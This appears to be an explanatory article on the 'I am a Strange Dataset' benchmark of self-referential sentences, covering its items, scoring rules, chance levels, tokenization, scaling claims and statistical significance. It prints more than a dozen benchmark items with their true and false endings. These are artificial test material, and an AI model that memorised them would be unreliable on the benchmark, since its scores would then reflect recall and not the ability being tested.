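# Does language models' near-chance performance on self-reference tasks improve with scale? How to make and judge such a claim

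## The test, the claim and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a program that learns, from a large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Some sentences make claims about themselves or the text they appear in, such as "This sentence has five words" and "This paper has six sections." Researchers call this metalinguistic self-reference. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the language models of January 2024 could handle it. Nearly all scored about as well as guessing would. Scores also seemed to rise slightly with model size, which raised the possibility that larger models would handle such sentences well.

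The correct word to complete "The penultimate word in this sentence is" is "is", because adding one word makes the existing "is" second-to-last. The completed sentence, "The penultimate word in this sentence is is", reads oddly but is true. Completing it with "sentence" makes it false, because "sentence" is the second-to-last word only before the new word is added.

### How the test works

Each item has a beginning and two possible endings with the same number of words. The false ending is accurate only for the beginning on its own, and the true ending only for the completed text. "The number of words in this sentence is" has eight words, so "eight" is the tempting wrong answer and "nine" is the right one. "This sentence" contains no verb, but either ending adds one, so "lacks a verb" is false and "has a verb" is true. One item is a short Python function whose last line calls the function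 itself. The text inside that call completes a claim about the function, saying either that it "recurses infinitely" (true) or that it "stops eventually" (false).

A model that fell into this trap on every item would score near zero. Averaged over the models, scores instead ranged from 47.7% on items about a word's position in the sentence to 62.6% on items that contain a question. An average near 50% could come from a model that has no real preference between the endings, or from one that falls into the trap on some items and avoids it on others.

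Four experts wrote the items. Each had several years of experience in computer science, linguistics or cognitive science, and they were encouraged to be as creative as possible. Of the 208 pairs they produced, 200 make up the test, three are worked examples for prompts, and five were used to screen the paid online workers described below. Ten more items went into a separate collection, "I am an Impossible Dataset", because they stumped even the experts until someone explained them. In one of these items, the letter counts of successive words give the first thirteen digits of pi.

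After the items were written, one expert tagged them by the knowledge they require, using ten tags. The most common tag covers negation and words such as "all" and "none" (94 items). The others are arithmetic (62), the location of words (55), units smaller than a word (48), sight, sound and taste (42), whether some element is present (31), grammar terms (25), mixtures such as English with Python or Spanish (24), hypothetical edits to the sentence (24) and questions (22). The counts add up to 427, so a typical item has about two tags. The test therefore measures counting, spelling and grammar along with self-reference, and a model can fail an item because it lacks any of these skills.

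To separate the two sources of difficulty, Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the pairs so that one sentence describes another. "The number of words in this sentence is nine" becomes "The number of words in the following sentence is nine", with the original sentence printed underneath. The counting is the same, but no sentence refers to itself. Models scored around chance on these controls too. Only GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did better on the controls than on the main test by every measure, and only one of its five differences (12 points) was well outside the margin of error. So most of the difficulty in 2024 came from parts of the task other than self-reference. If scores on the main test do rise with model size, larger models may just be getting better at counting words.

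The encrypted test items are on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, alongside a script that decrypts them. The encryption is meant to keep them out of training text gathered from the web. A model that had seen the answers in training could score well from memory, and its score would be no evidence of the ability being tested. The protection is partial, since the paper prints more than a dozen items in plain text.

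### What people score

A score of 55% is hard to interpret unless we know what a competent reader would score. Thrush and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge all 400 statements (200 pairs, each with a true and a false version). Up to ten workers judged each statement, and the two versions of a pair went into different batches. The workers had to be in the United States, hold the site's "master" status, have at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate, and answer five practice statements correctly. They could search the web or use a translator, but could not use ChatGPT.

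They scored 89.25% on a measure based on judging each statement separately as true or false, and 93% on one based on comparing the two statements in a pair. GPT-4, the best model on both measures, scored 60.25% and 66%, or 29 and 27 points lower.

The comparison is reasonably fair, because the workers' instructions were nearly the same as the prompt given to the models, including its six worked examples. But the human figures are calculated from the shares of workers who answered "true" and "false", so on the stricter measure a statement counts as correct when most of the workers got it right. A majority of ten people usually does better than one of them alone, so the typical worker may well have scored lower. The abstract also calls the workers "untrained", which is not quite right, since they had passed a screening test. The basic finding still holds, because the gap of nearly 30 points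 is large enough to allow for a lower human baseline.

There is no human score for the other half of the test, in which a model must prefer the true ending to the false one without instructions.

### The models, and what "close to chance" means

A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers that are set during training and then determine the model's output. "7B" means seven billion parameters. The 2024 test covered eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed models, which outsiders can query only through the owner's interface.

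| Parameters | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Llama 2, Mistral 0.1 | Llama 2, Starling, Mistral 0.2 |
| 13 billion | Llama 2 | Llama 2 |
| "8x7B" | Mixtral 0.1 | Mixtral 0.1 |
| 70 billion | Llama 2 | Llama 2 |
| Not listed | none | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2 |

A base model is trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The difference matters because the test sometimes asks a model a question and sometimes only compares the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, and a base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Mixtral has an unusual label because it runs only part of its network at a time, so its size depends on whether one counts the whole network or only the part running.

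A model favours the ending to which it assigns the higher probability. Given a beginning, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each of the two endings. Researchers work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because logarithms turn the multiplication of many small numbers into addition. Suppose a model gives the false ending "sentence" a probability of 0.05 and the correct ending "is" a probability of 0.02. The log-probabilities are about −3.0 and −3.9, so the model gets the item wrong, even though it hasn't generated any text. Papers often report the log-probability with the sign reversed, as "loss", in which case lower is better.

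The chance level is the average score of a responder with no relevant ability. When one of two endings is true, random guessing is correct half the time, so the chance level is 50%. Other scoring rules can give a different level. Thrush and colleagues list 50% for all six of their measures, but many of the open-weight models scored far below that on the measure that uses a written answer, often because they never wrote "true" or "false".

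"Near chance" is a looser phrase, which can mean either that a score is statistically indistinguishable from 50% given the number of items, or that it is only a few points above 50%, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. When the open-weight models had to prefer one ending over the other, they scored between 52.5% and 57%, each with a margin of error of about seven points, so they were near chance in both senses. GPT-4 scored between 59.25% and 66%, which is not near chance in either sense, though it might be in the second if the standard is human performance. These scores date from early 2024, and all of the models are now old.

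### The claim in three strengths

Thrush and colleagues wrote in their abstract that all models performed close to chance, "though we find some steady improvement with model scale". They kept this wording in the peer-reviewed version, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in August 2024. The two findings are compatible because average scores can rise from one model size to the next while all staying within a few points of 50%.

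The results section calls the improvement "a clear scaling trend". This is a stronger claim, because a scaling trend is a systematic relation between score and size that we would expect to see again in different models of the same sizes. The claim applies only if the measure based on written reasoning is left out because its scores vary too much, and it rests on four average scores, one for each size of open-weight model.

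In their conclusion, Thrush and colleagues go further and report evidence that "scale beyond 70B parameters may be needed" before models perform comparably to people. The largest tested models of known size had 70 billion parameters, so this claim extends beyond the models in the trend. It is also only a claim that greater size may be necessary for human-like scores, not that it would be sufficient. Thrush and colleagues were unsure whether it would be. They ask in the results whether the trend will continue, and in an appendix whether the models' "wrong biases" will change "simply with model scale".

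A reader can accept the abstract's version of the claim but reject the conclusion's, and the two need different evidence. Later papers that cite the test have tended to report the low scores but not the trend. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, say that models scored at or near chance and that GPT-4 did better but remained well below people. They do not mention model size. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, include how well models understand a sentence like "This sentence is short" among their research directions, and cite only the 2024 test for it.

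### Sentences about themselves, and questions to a model about itself

The 2024 test requires both metalinguistic language and self-reference, which can occur separately. Schneider and Anastasopoulos call a sentence metalinguistic when it is about language and not the external world. "The expression 'kick the bucket' is an idiom" is metalinguistic but not self-referential, because it is about a different piece of language. When Hofstadter says "I am Douglas Hofstadter", he refers to himself but makes no claim about words.

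The test mostly leaves out paradoxes in which a sentence concerns its own truth. "This sentence is false" has no consistent truth value, whereas anyone can check "The number of words in this sentence is nine" by counting. Models seem to have a special difficulty with circular truth. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested four open-weight models on sets of statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle but have exactly one consistent solution. The models wrongly declared these sets contradictory 31 percentage points more often than they did matched sets with the circle removed. A model could have this difficulty with logic and still count words perfectly.

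A more serious confusion comes from using "self-reference" for questions that ask a model about itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "What is the second character of your output?" about a prompt they had not yet answered, then ran the prompt to check. Before special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment by Laine and colleagues, in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. All of them scored only marginally above chance.

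These results resemble the 2024 findings but were measured differently. A sentence has the same word count whichever model reads it, but the second character of a model's output depends on the model, so a larger model faces a different set of correct answers from a smaller one. The baseline also depends on the model. If a model produces even numbers 80% of the time, as in an example from Binder and colleagues, always predicting "even" scores 80% without any self-knowledge.

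Evidence that larger models do better on one task does not show that they do better on another, either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including whether they would give in to a user's pushback or misuse a tool. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

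Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, use "self-reference" in another sense, to mean a model's ability to recognise which messages in a conversation are its own. Seven of the 25 open-weight models they tested could do this. The ability was only loosely correlated with total parameter count (rank correlation 0.42), and some models of 27 to 36 billion parameters showed no sign of it. These results don't count for or against the 2024 claim, which is about sentences that describe their own words.

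## Scoring the answers and finding the chance level

Thrush and colleagues scored their models with four rules. They applied two of them both with and without worked examples in the prompt, which makes six measures. Different rules can give different results for the same model on the same pair of statements, and what a score of 50% means depends on the rule.

### Four rules applied to one pair

This example uses an imaginary model and the pair "The number of words in this sentence is nine" (true) and "The number of words in this sentence is eight" (false). In the formulas below, L is the loss (lower is better) and the vertical bar means "given".

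For the generation rule, the model receives the beginning of the sentence and no instructions. It earns one point if

L(true ending | beginning) < L(false ending | beginning)

and nothing otherwise. Suppose it gives "eight" a probability of 0.04 and "nine" a probability of 0.03. The losses are 3.2 and 3.5, so the model has fallen into the trap and scores 0.

For the true/false rule, the model receives a complete statement and an instruction to say whether it is true. The scorer compares the losses of the two possible answers. The model earns half a point if

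L("True" | true statement) < L("False" | true statement)

and another half if "False" has the lower loss after the false statement. Suppose the model gives "True" 0.7 and "False" 0.2 after the true statement, and 0.6 and 0.3 after the false one. It favours "True" both times and scores ½.

The relative rule uses the same four probabilities. The scorer divides the loss of "True" by the loss of "False" for each statement, and the model earns one point if the ratio is lower for the true statement. Here the ratios are 0.22 for the true statement and 0.42 for the false one, so the model scores 1, even though it would have called both statements true. (A ratio of losses is not quite the same as the odds of "True" against "False". The two can rank the statements differently if the model puts much of its probability on other words.)

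Under the written-reasoning rule, the model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and a program searches the text for the words "true" and "false". The model earns half a point on the true statement if its reply contains "true" and not "false", and half a point on the false statement if its reply contains "false" and not "true". Suppose its reply to the true statement ends with "so the statement is true" and its reply to the false one ends with "there are nine words, not eight". The second reply is correct but earns nothing because it lacks the word "false", so the total is ½.

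Thrush and colleagues suggest that the scoring rules that compare the two versions of a statement may be fairer, because a single statement can be ambiguous. For example, they count "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." as true. GPT-4 called it false, which is defensible, since the question assumes it has no answer. The other version ends "It just doesn't", which is more clearly false, so comparing the two still has a right answer.

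### Scores of exactly 50%

A model that always answers "True" gets every true statement right and every false one wrong. Under the true/false rule, it earns half a point on each of the 200 pairs and scores exactly 50%, and a model that always answers "False" gets the same score. If a model answers "True" with probability q regardless of the statement, its expected score is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for any q. The chance level is therefore 50% for any model whose answers don't depend on whether the statement is true.

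The habits differ in how much the scores vary. Llama 2 7B chat scored 50.00 ± 0.75 on the true/false rule with worked examples. The narrow margin mostly shows that the model hardly ever changed its answer within a pair, and it shouldn't be read as a precise finding that the model has no ability. A pair's score differs from ½ only when the model gives different answers to the two statements. Someone flipping a coin would give different answers on about 100 of the 200 pairs and have a margin of about five points. A margin of 0.75 points fits about two such pairs, one with both answers right and one with both wrong. These estimates are calculated from the published scores and are not results from the paper, but they agree with its breakdown by tag, in which the model scored 50.00 ± 0.00 on six of the ten tags, including arithmetic.

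The model would get the same result by answering "True" every time or by answering "True" to both statements in some pairs and "False" to both in others. Its probabilities may still have carried some information about which statement was true, shifting in the right direction without changing the answer, as the imaginary model's did. The relative rule can detect such shifts. With the same prompt, which included worked examples, Llama 2 70B chat scored 50.00% on the true/false rule and 57.50% on the relative rule.

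The same thing happens in tests of grammar. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) asked 19 models which of two sentences, labelled with letters, was standard Ukrainian, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten models picked the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model picked the same sentence both times on only 19% of pairs, yet its accuracy was 84.6%.

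The model's preference for one letter seems unlikely to explain most of this high accuracy, though Babarytskyi and colleagues largely attribute it to that. Their score averages the model's leaning toward the correct sentence over the two orders. A fixed preference for a letter helps the correct sentence in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so the preference cancels out and the score depends on the sentences. A better explanation is that the model could often identify the correct sentence, but its preference for a letter was too strong for this to change its answer.

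An average score can also hide a model's pattern of answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a letter-counting test with a random baseline of 33%. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave one fixed count, usually "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Neither group was actually counting. A table of how often each model gave each answer shows the difference.

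### Answers that earn nothing

The written-reasoning rule has a different chance level because a reply scores zero if it contains both words or neither. If a model guesses every time and gives usable answers to a share f of the statements, half of those answers will be right on average. Its expected score is therefore f/2, which is 50% only if every answer is usable.

Llama 2 70B base scored 2.5%, earning credit on 10 of the 400 statements. A guesser who gave usable answers to 5% of the statements would score the same on average. Mistral 0.1 base earned no credit. Open-weight models often wrote neither "true" nor "false", so these scores do not show that the models are worse than a coin flip at telling true statements from false ones. Base models may also have lost credit by answering the question and then continuing with invented examples, which would probably put both words in the reply.

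The search can also reject correct answers. One worked example in the prompt for the control test includes both "It is not true that" and "the statement is false", and a model that copied this style would get no points for a correct answer. The search can accept answers with faulty reasoning too. GPT-4 had to judge the statement "The numerical digit symbol '1' appears in this sentence exactly 1 plus one times." The statement is true because the digit appears twice, but GPT-4 called it true after counting one digit and one word "one", and its answer was marked correct.

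Format failures hardly affect GPT-4's score, since at most seven of its replies contained both words or neither. A guesser with that many format failures would score at least 49%, and GPT-4 scored 66%. For most of the open-weight models, the score can't be interpreted without knowing what share of the answers were usable. As a possible remedy, Thrush and colleagues mention following the model's reasoning with a question that requires "True" or "False" and comparing the probabilities of the two words. They kept the text search so that their toolkit would include a measure that works without log-probabilities.

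### Removing the self-reference

The same rules apply to the 95 control pairs, in which one sentence describes another. GPT-4 showed a clear gain on these pairs only under the true/false rule without worked examples, where it gained 12.11 ± 6.84 points. This is probably its cleanest comparison, because the prompts with worked examples use partly different examples for the control.

Across all models and all probability-based measures, only two of the 63 differences between the control and the original pairs are larger than their margins. One is GPT-4's gain, and the other is a loss of 4.74 points for Mistral 0.1 base. Under the generation rule, removing self-reference did not raise the score of any of the eleven open-weight models.

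Similar scores on the two versions do not show that self-reference is easy for these models. A model that cannot count the words in a sentence will guess on both versions, so its scores will be about equal however hard self-reference is for it. The control can measure the effect of self-reference only in a model that can do the rest of the task. GPT-4 came closest to doing so in 2024, and it did better on the control. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that self-reference may turn out to be the bottleneck for many models.

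The written-reasoning scores changed much more, in both directions. Llama 2 7B base gained 30.53 points on the control, and Llama 2 70B chat lost 25.79. Under the f/2 formula, a guesser's share of usable answers would have to rise by about 61 percentage points to produce the gain and fall by about 52 to produce the loss. The new prompt probably changed how often the models answered in the required form, which has little to do with whether they understand sentences about themselves.

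### Counting, spelling and tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters in it. Thrush and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for the low scores, but they ran no tests to separate the effects of different tokenizers.

The paper's results suggest that hidden letters were not GPT-4's main problem. On the measures based on probabilities, GPT-4 scored between 61% and 73% on the 48 items about letters and other parts of words, and between 53% and 55% on the 62 arithmetic items. If hidden letters were the main obstacle, the first group should have been harder. The groups are small and an item can belong to both, so this is only suggestive.

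Tokens do not make letter counting impossible in principle, either. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", a model that has learned that "straw" contains one "r" and "berry" contains two can add them to get three. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store these counts for every token.

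Experiments on related tasks also count against the simplest version of the explanation, that more tokens mean more errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting lists of random strings than the comparison lists, even where each string took about four times as many tokens. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for 2,007 words in tasks with spelling constraints. Word length in letters predicted success better than token count did, although token count had some effect for words of five or six letters.

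Spelling could still produce a trend with model size. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts about a word's letters from the model's internal activity. When the word appeared in a sentence with no question about it, the probes could recover its first and last letters in all 16 models, but the amount of letter information did not grow reliably with model size. When the prompt included a question about the letters, more information appeared just before the model answered, and this added information grew with model size.

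Acharya and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but their results suggest that larger models are better at retrieving spelling information when a question requires it. That would raise scores on some items in *I am a Strange Dataset* even if the models handled self-reference no better. Model families also often use different tokenizers, which further complicates comparisons between them.

Token counts also affect the generation rule, because the two endings of an item may have different numbers of tokens and each extra token usually adds to the total loss. The published formula doesn't specify whether L is this total or an average per token, and the choice can change accuracy considerably. Ukrainian, for example, has a special form of a name for addressing someone. In the sentences used by Babarytskyi and colleagues, this form was on average about half a token longer than the ordinary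 one. Models preferred the correct form in 15.3% of pairs by total probability and in 32.3% by the average per token. For another kind of error, phrases modelled on Russian ones, averaging lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 64.9%.

Both scores for the special form are far below 50% because the models consistently preferred the wrong form. A model's general preference for some words over others can therefore push its score well above or below 50%. The chance level under the generation rule is the score expected from random guessing, but a language model with no understanding of self-reference may not guess at random.

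### How the scoring rule changes the size trend

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model knows about language. The first gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The second puts the phrase in a prompt and asks which word is most likely to come next, which also requires the model to understand the question. Hu and Levy tested six models on four kinds of task, and comparing the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. For models that scored above chance, prompts about grammar worked better when they showed both sentences of a pair than when they showed one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

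Prompts can affect the trend with scale because they can lower smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared easier and harder formats on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared reading the models' probabilities directly with prompting the models. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared choosing from a set of answers with producing an answer freely. The gap in scores between the easier and the harder format generally shrank as models grew.

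The Pythia models were an exception, as their gap stayed fairly flat across sizes. The relation with size was also not statistically significant for trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. But where the pattern holds, a harder format makes scores rise more steeply with size than the underlying ability does.

Which scoring method gives higher accuracy can depend on the model's size. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the scorer compared probabilities, and larger models did better when prompted. In an invented example, a small model scores 80% by probabilities and 72% by prompts, while a large one scores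 83% and 90%. Size then appears to add 3 percentage points by probabilities but 18 by prompts. In the study, the two methods also often gave different answers on the same item, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Song and colleagues suggest that larger, newer models understand such prompts better. Because these models are newer as well as larger, size may not be the only cause. In the Ukrainian study, the four models that most often kept to the same sentence after a swap were all instruction-trained, and the smallest had only 4 billion parameters. No base model came close, including two with 12 billion. Comparing small base models with large chat models could therefore show a size trend that mostly reflects the difference in training.

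Prompts can give higher scores than direct probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". Prompts gave higher accuracy in nearly all models, and the few exceptions were smaller models. The paper defines accuracy as the proportion of "TRUE" responses. If that refers to the models' answers, a tendency to agree would raise the prompted scores. Either way, it is not safe to assume that one method always reveals more ability than the other.

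The three Llama 2 base models answered the same items on the 2024 test, and their scores show how much the rule can matter.

| Scoring rule | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 55.50% | 56.00% | 57.00% |
| True/false, no examples | 50.00% | 51.50% | 53.25% |
| True/false, with examples | 50.50% | 53.75% | 55.25% |
| Relative, no examples | 48.50% | 50.50% | 60.00% |
| Relative, with examples | 55.50% | 59.50% | 57.50% |
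| Written reasoning | 5.25% | 4.50% | 2.50% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the score rises by 1.5 points under the generation rule and by 11.5 points under the relative rule without examples, but falls under the written-reasoning rule. The generation and relative scores have margins of error of about seven points, so the differences in how much they rise could be luck. But the score rises least on the only measure without instructions, as Hu and Frank would predict.

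Thrush and colleagues report a trend in the average of the five measures based on probabilities. Four of them require the model to respond to a question about truth, so part of any rise could come from larger models handling the question better. They sensibly left out written reasoning, citing its high variance. A stronger reason to leave it out is that its scores depend so much on the form of the answers that including them would have mixed a trend in format with a trend in ability.

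Giving the same answer every time can also hide a trend. On the true/false rule with examples, the Llama 2 chat models scored 50.00%, 51.50% and 50.00% in order of size. Even if the larger models were better at distinguishing true statements from false ones, their scores would stay near 50% until the improvement was large enough to change their answers.

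## Telling weak ability from guessing

A model that guesses on all 200 pairs will rarely get exactly 100 right. It might get 94, or it might get 109 and score 54.5% with no ability at all. Before we credit a model with a weak ability, we need to know how much scores vary by chance.

### How far luck can move a score

Under the generation and relative rules, each pair is simply right or wrong. If a model has probability p of getting a pair right, the standard error of its score on n pairs is

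SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy, p. For a guesser on 200 pairs, it is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time, so a guesser will usually score between 43% and 57%. Under a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly flags a guesser one time in twenty, a model must therefore score about 57% to count as better than guessing.

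A score of 57% is borderline. The p-value is the probability that a guesser would land at least as far from 50% as the model did. For 114 correct pairs, it is 0.048 by the usual bell-curve approximation but 0.056 by exact counting, which requires 115 correct pairs to get below 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a similar case from a much larger test. Two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, and the difference was significant by one standard method (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054). It makes little sense to treat scores just above and just below such a threshold as different kinds of result.

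Margins of error are narrower under the true/false rule, especially for models that usually repeat one answer. This is why Starling's 54% on the true/false rule without examples was significantly above chance (± 2.75), while its 57% on the relative rule was not (± 7).

These margins describe uncertainty about questions outside the test. The open-weight models' probabilities are fixed, so running the same 200 pairs again would give essentially the same scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary larger population, so the standard error measures how well the score reflects skill on that population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance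 on the wider population "generalized accuracy". GPT-4's score of 66% on these pairs therefore needs an error bar only when it is used as evidence that GPT-4 can handle similar sentences.

The items were not really a random draw, because four experts wrote them and each may have had favourite tricks. Similar items carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Suppose each of the four experts wrote 50 of the 200 pairs, and scores on items by the same expert had a correlation of only 0.02. The variance would be multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or almost doubled, and the standard error for a guesser would rise from 3.5 to 5 points. The published margins could therefore be too narrow.

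### What a score near 50% can rule out

A weak ability can easily go unnoticed on 200 pairs. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an ability of a given size. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the model's true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 200 pairs |
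|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 80% |
| 55% | 780 | 30% |
| 52.5% | 3,100 | 10% |

Halving the distance between a model's true accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to distinguish it from guessing. *I am a Strange Dataset* is about the right size to detect a true accuracy of 60%, but it would miss a true accuracy of 55% more often than not. Any significant score from a model with a true accuracy of 55% would overstate its ability, because a score has to be at least 57% to be significant.

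A model that doesn't score significantly above chance may still have some ability. Llama 2 70B chat scored 52.5% ± 7 on generation, which is compatible with guessing and also with a true accuracy of 59%. To support a claim that a model has almost no ability, the whole interval would have to lie close to 50%. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,400 pairs.

Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, but his purpose is to compare models. In his worked example, detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes 969 questions.

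A test can also get more evidence from the same questions. Where the test allows it, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, rather than by whether that answer ranked first. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% by probability and 75% when each answer is rounded to right or wrong. But rounding also makes the scores about five times as variable. Those figures imply that the unrounded score would need fewer than half as many questions to show that the model was above 50%. Most of the 2024 measures round this way, so they may have discarded some evidence of weak ability.

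### The 2024 scores

GPT-4 was significantly above chance on all five measures reported for it. Its lowest score was 59.25 ± 4.25, so luck is a poor explanation.

The other models are harder to judge. The table of results has 63 scores based on log-probabilities, four of them for GPT-4. Thrush and colleagues mark ten of the other 59 as significantly above chance. Llama 2 70B base has three of these ten, Llama 2 13B base has two, and five other models have one each. Seven more scores have a lower limit of exactly 50%, so a slightly different method could have changed the count.

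If 59 guessers took the test independently, about 1.5 would score significantly above chance on average, and there would be a 78% chance of at least one such score. This is the multiple testing problem, in which a result that would be surprising on its own is likely to appear by luck somewhere in a large table. But ten scores were significantly above chance, many more than the expected 1.5, and none of the 59 was significantly below 50%. Something other than independent luck probably contributed, though it need not have been an understanding of self-reference.

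The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 63 tests, a score needs a p-value below about 0.0008. Estimates from the published margins suggest that all four of GPT-4's scores pass. Of the other ten, Mixtral base's 58.5% on the true/false rule without examples clearly passes, Llama 2 70B base's 55.25% with examples is close to the threshold, and the other eight fail.

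Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it misses many weak abilities. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it keeps. It keeps four to six of the same ten estimates, depending on how one calculates the p-values.

A result can survive a correction and still be unstable. Mixtral base scored 58.5% without worked examples in the prompt but 51.75% with them. If the first score reflects an ability to judge these sentences, the model lost most of that ability when the prompt showed how to do the task.

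### Why eleven scores above 50% are not eleven confirmations

All eleven open-weight models scored above 50% on generation, but none significantly. If they had all been guessing independently, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 2,000. This suggests, but does not establish, that at least some of the models had a little ability.

The models' scores are not independent, because all the models answered the same 200 pairs. If the true ending happens to contain the more common word in 110 of those pairs, every model that favors common words will tend to score above 50%. Six of the eleven models are also versions of Llama 2: three base models and the three chat models trained from them.

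How much this matters depends on the correlation r between two models' results across items. If r is the same for every pair of models, the standard error of the eleven-model average is

SE = 3.5 × √((1 + 10r)/11)

in percentage points. The average generation score was 54%. With r = 0, the standard error is 1.1 points and the average is very clearly above chance. With r = 0.5, it is 2.6 points and the p-value is about 0.12, so eleven models provide about as much information as two independent ones.

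r can't be calculated from the published scores. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between models with neighbouring ranks. Models that are close to guessing may agree less because they share less knowledge, but they may also share preferences for certain words, which would increase agreement.

Researchers with item-level results don't need to assume a value for r. They can calculate the share of the eleven models that got each pair right, then treat the 200 shares as the data. For a whole table of scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Romano–Wolf correction for correlated tests with at least 30 items. This correction estimates how high the top scores would get by luck, using resampling that keeps the models' answers to the same item together. It is usually less strict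 than Bonferroni's correction when the models' results are strongly correlated.

### Showing the model only the endings

A model can score above chance without understanding the task by following a surface cue, a feature of the wording that happens to go with the right answer, such as word frequency or the presence of "not". Even perfect error bars can't rule this out, because a model that follows the cue can score above chance on any number of items.

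The 2024 results by tag give some reason for suspicion. On items about negation and words such as "all" and "none", 25 of the 59 scores from models other than GPT-4 were significantly above chance. On arithmetic items, only two scores were, both under the generation rule. The negation group has more items, which makes significance easier to reach, but its average score was also higher (57.3% against 51.75%).

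In several of the printed items, the false ending is negative and the true one is positive, as in "lacks a verb" and "has a verb", "No" and "Yes", or "not 'dog'" and "actually 'dog'". A model that tends to answer "False" to negative statements would get these right without checking anything. Other items don't fit this pattern, and some negation items may be easier because they require no counting.

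GPT-3.5 Turbo's best score shows how much one group of items can raise an overall result. Under the relative rule with examples, it scored 61% overall and 71.7% on negation items. By subtraction, it got about 52% of the remaining items right. GPT-4 also did better on negation items, but it got about 60% of the others right under the same rule.

In generation, by contrast, all eleven open-weight models scored above 50% on the arithmetic items, averaging 56.7%. When asked whether the same statements were true, they averaged between 50% and 51% on each of the four measures. If they could count the words, they would probably have done better at both tasks. They may instead have preferred certain numbers, which happened to favour the true endings.

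An endings-only check can test this. For the generation rule, the tester removes the beginning of each sentence, or replaces it with a neutral phrase such as "The answer is", and records which of the two endings has the lower loss. For "The number of words in this sentence is", the model would have to prefer "nine" to "eight" without knowing what either number describes. For the true/false and relative rules, the tester puts only the ending in the prompt and asks whether it is true. Thrush and colleagues report no such check.

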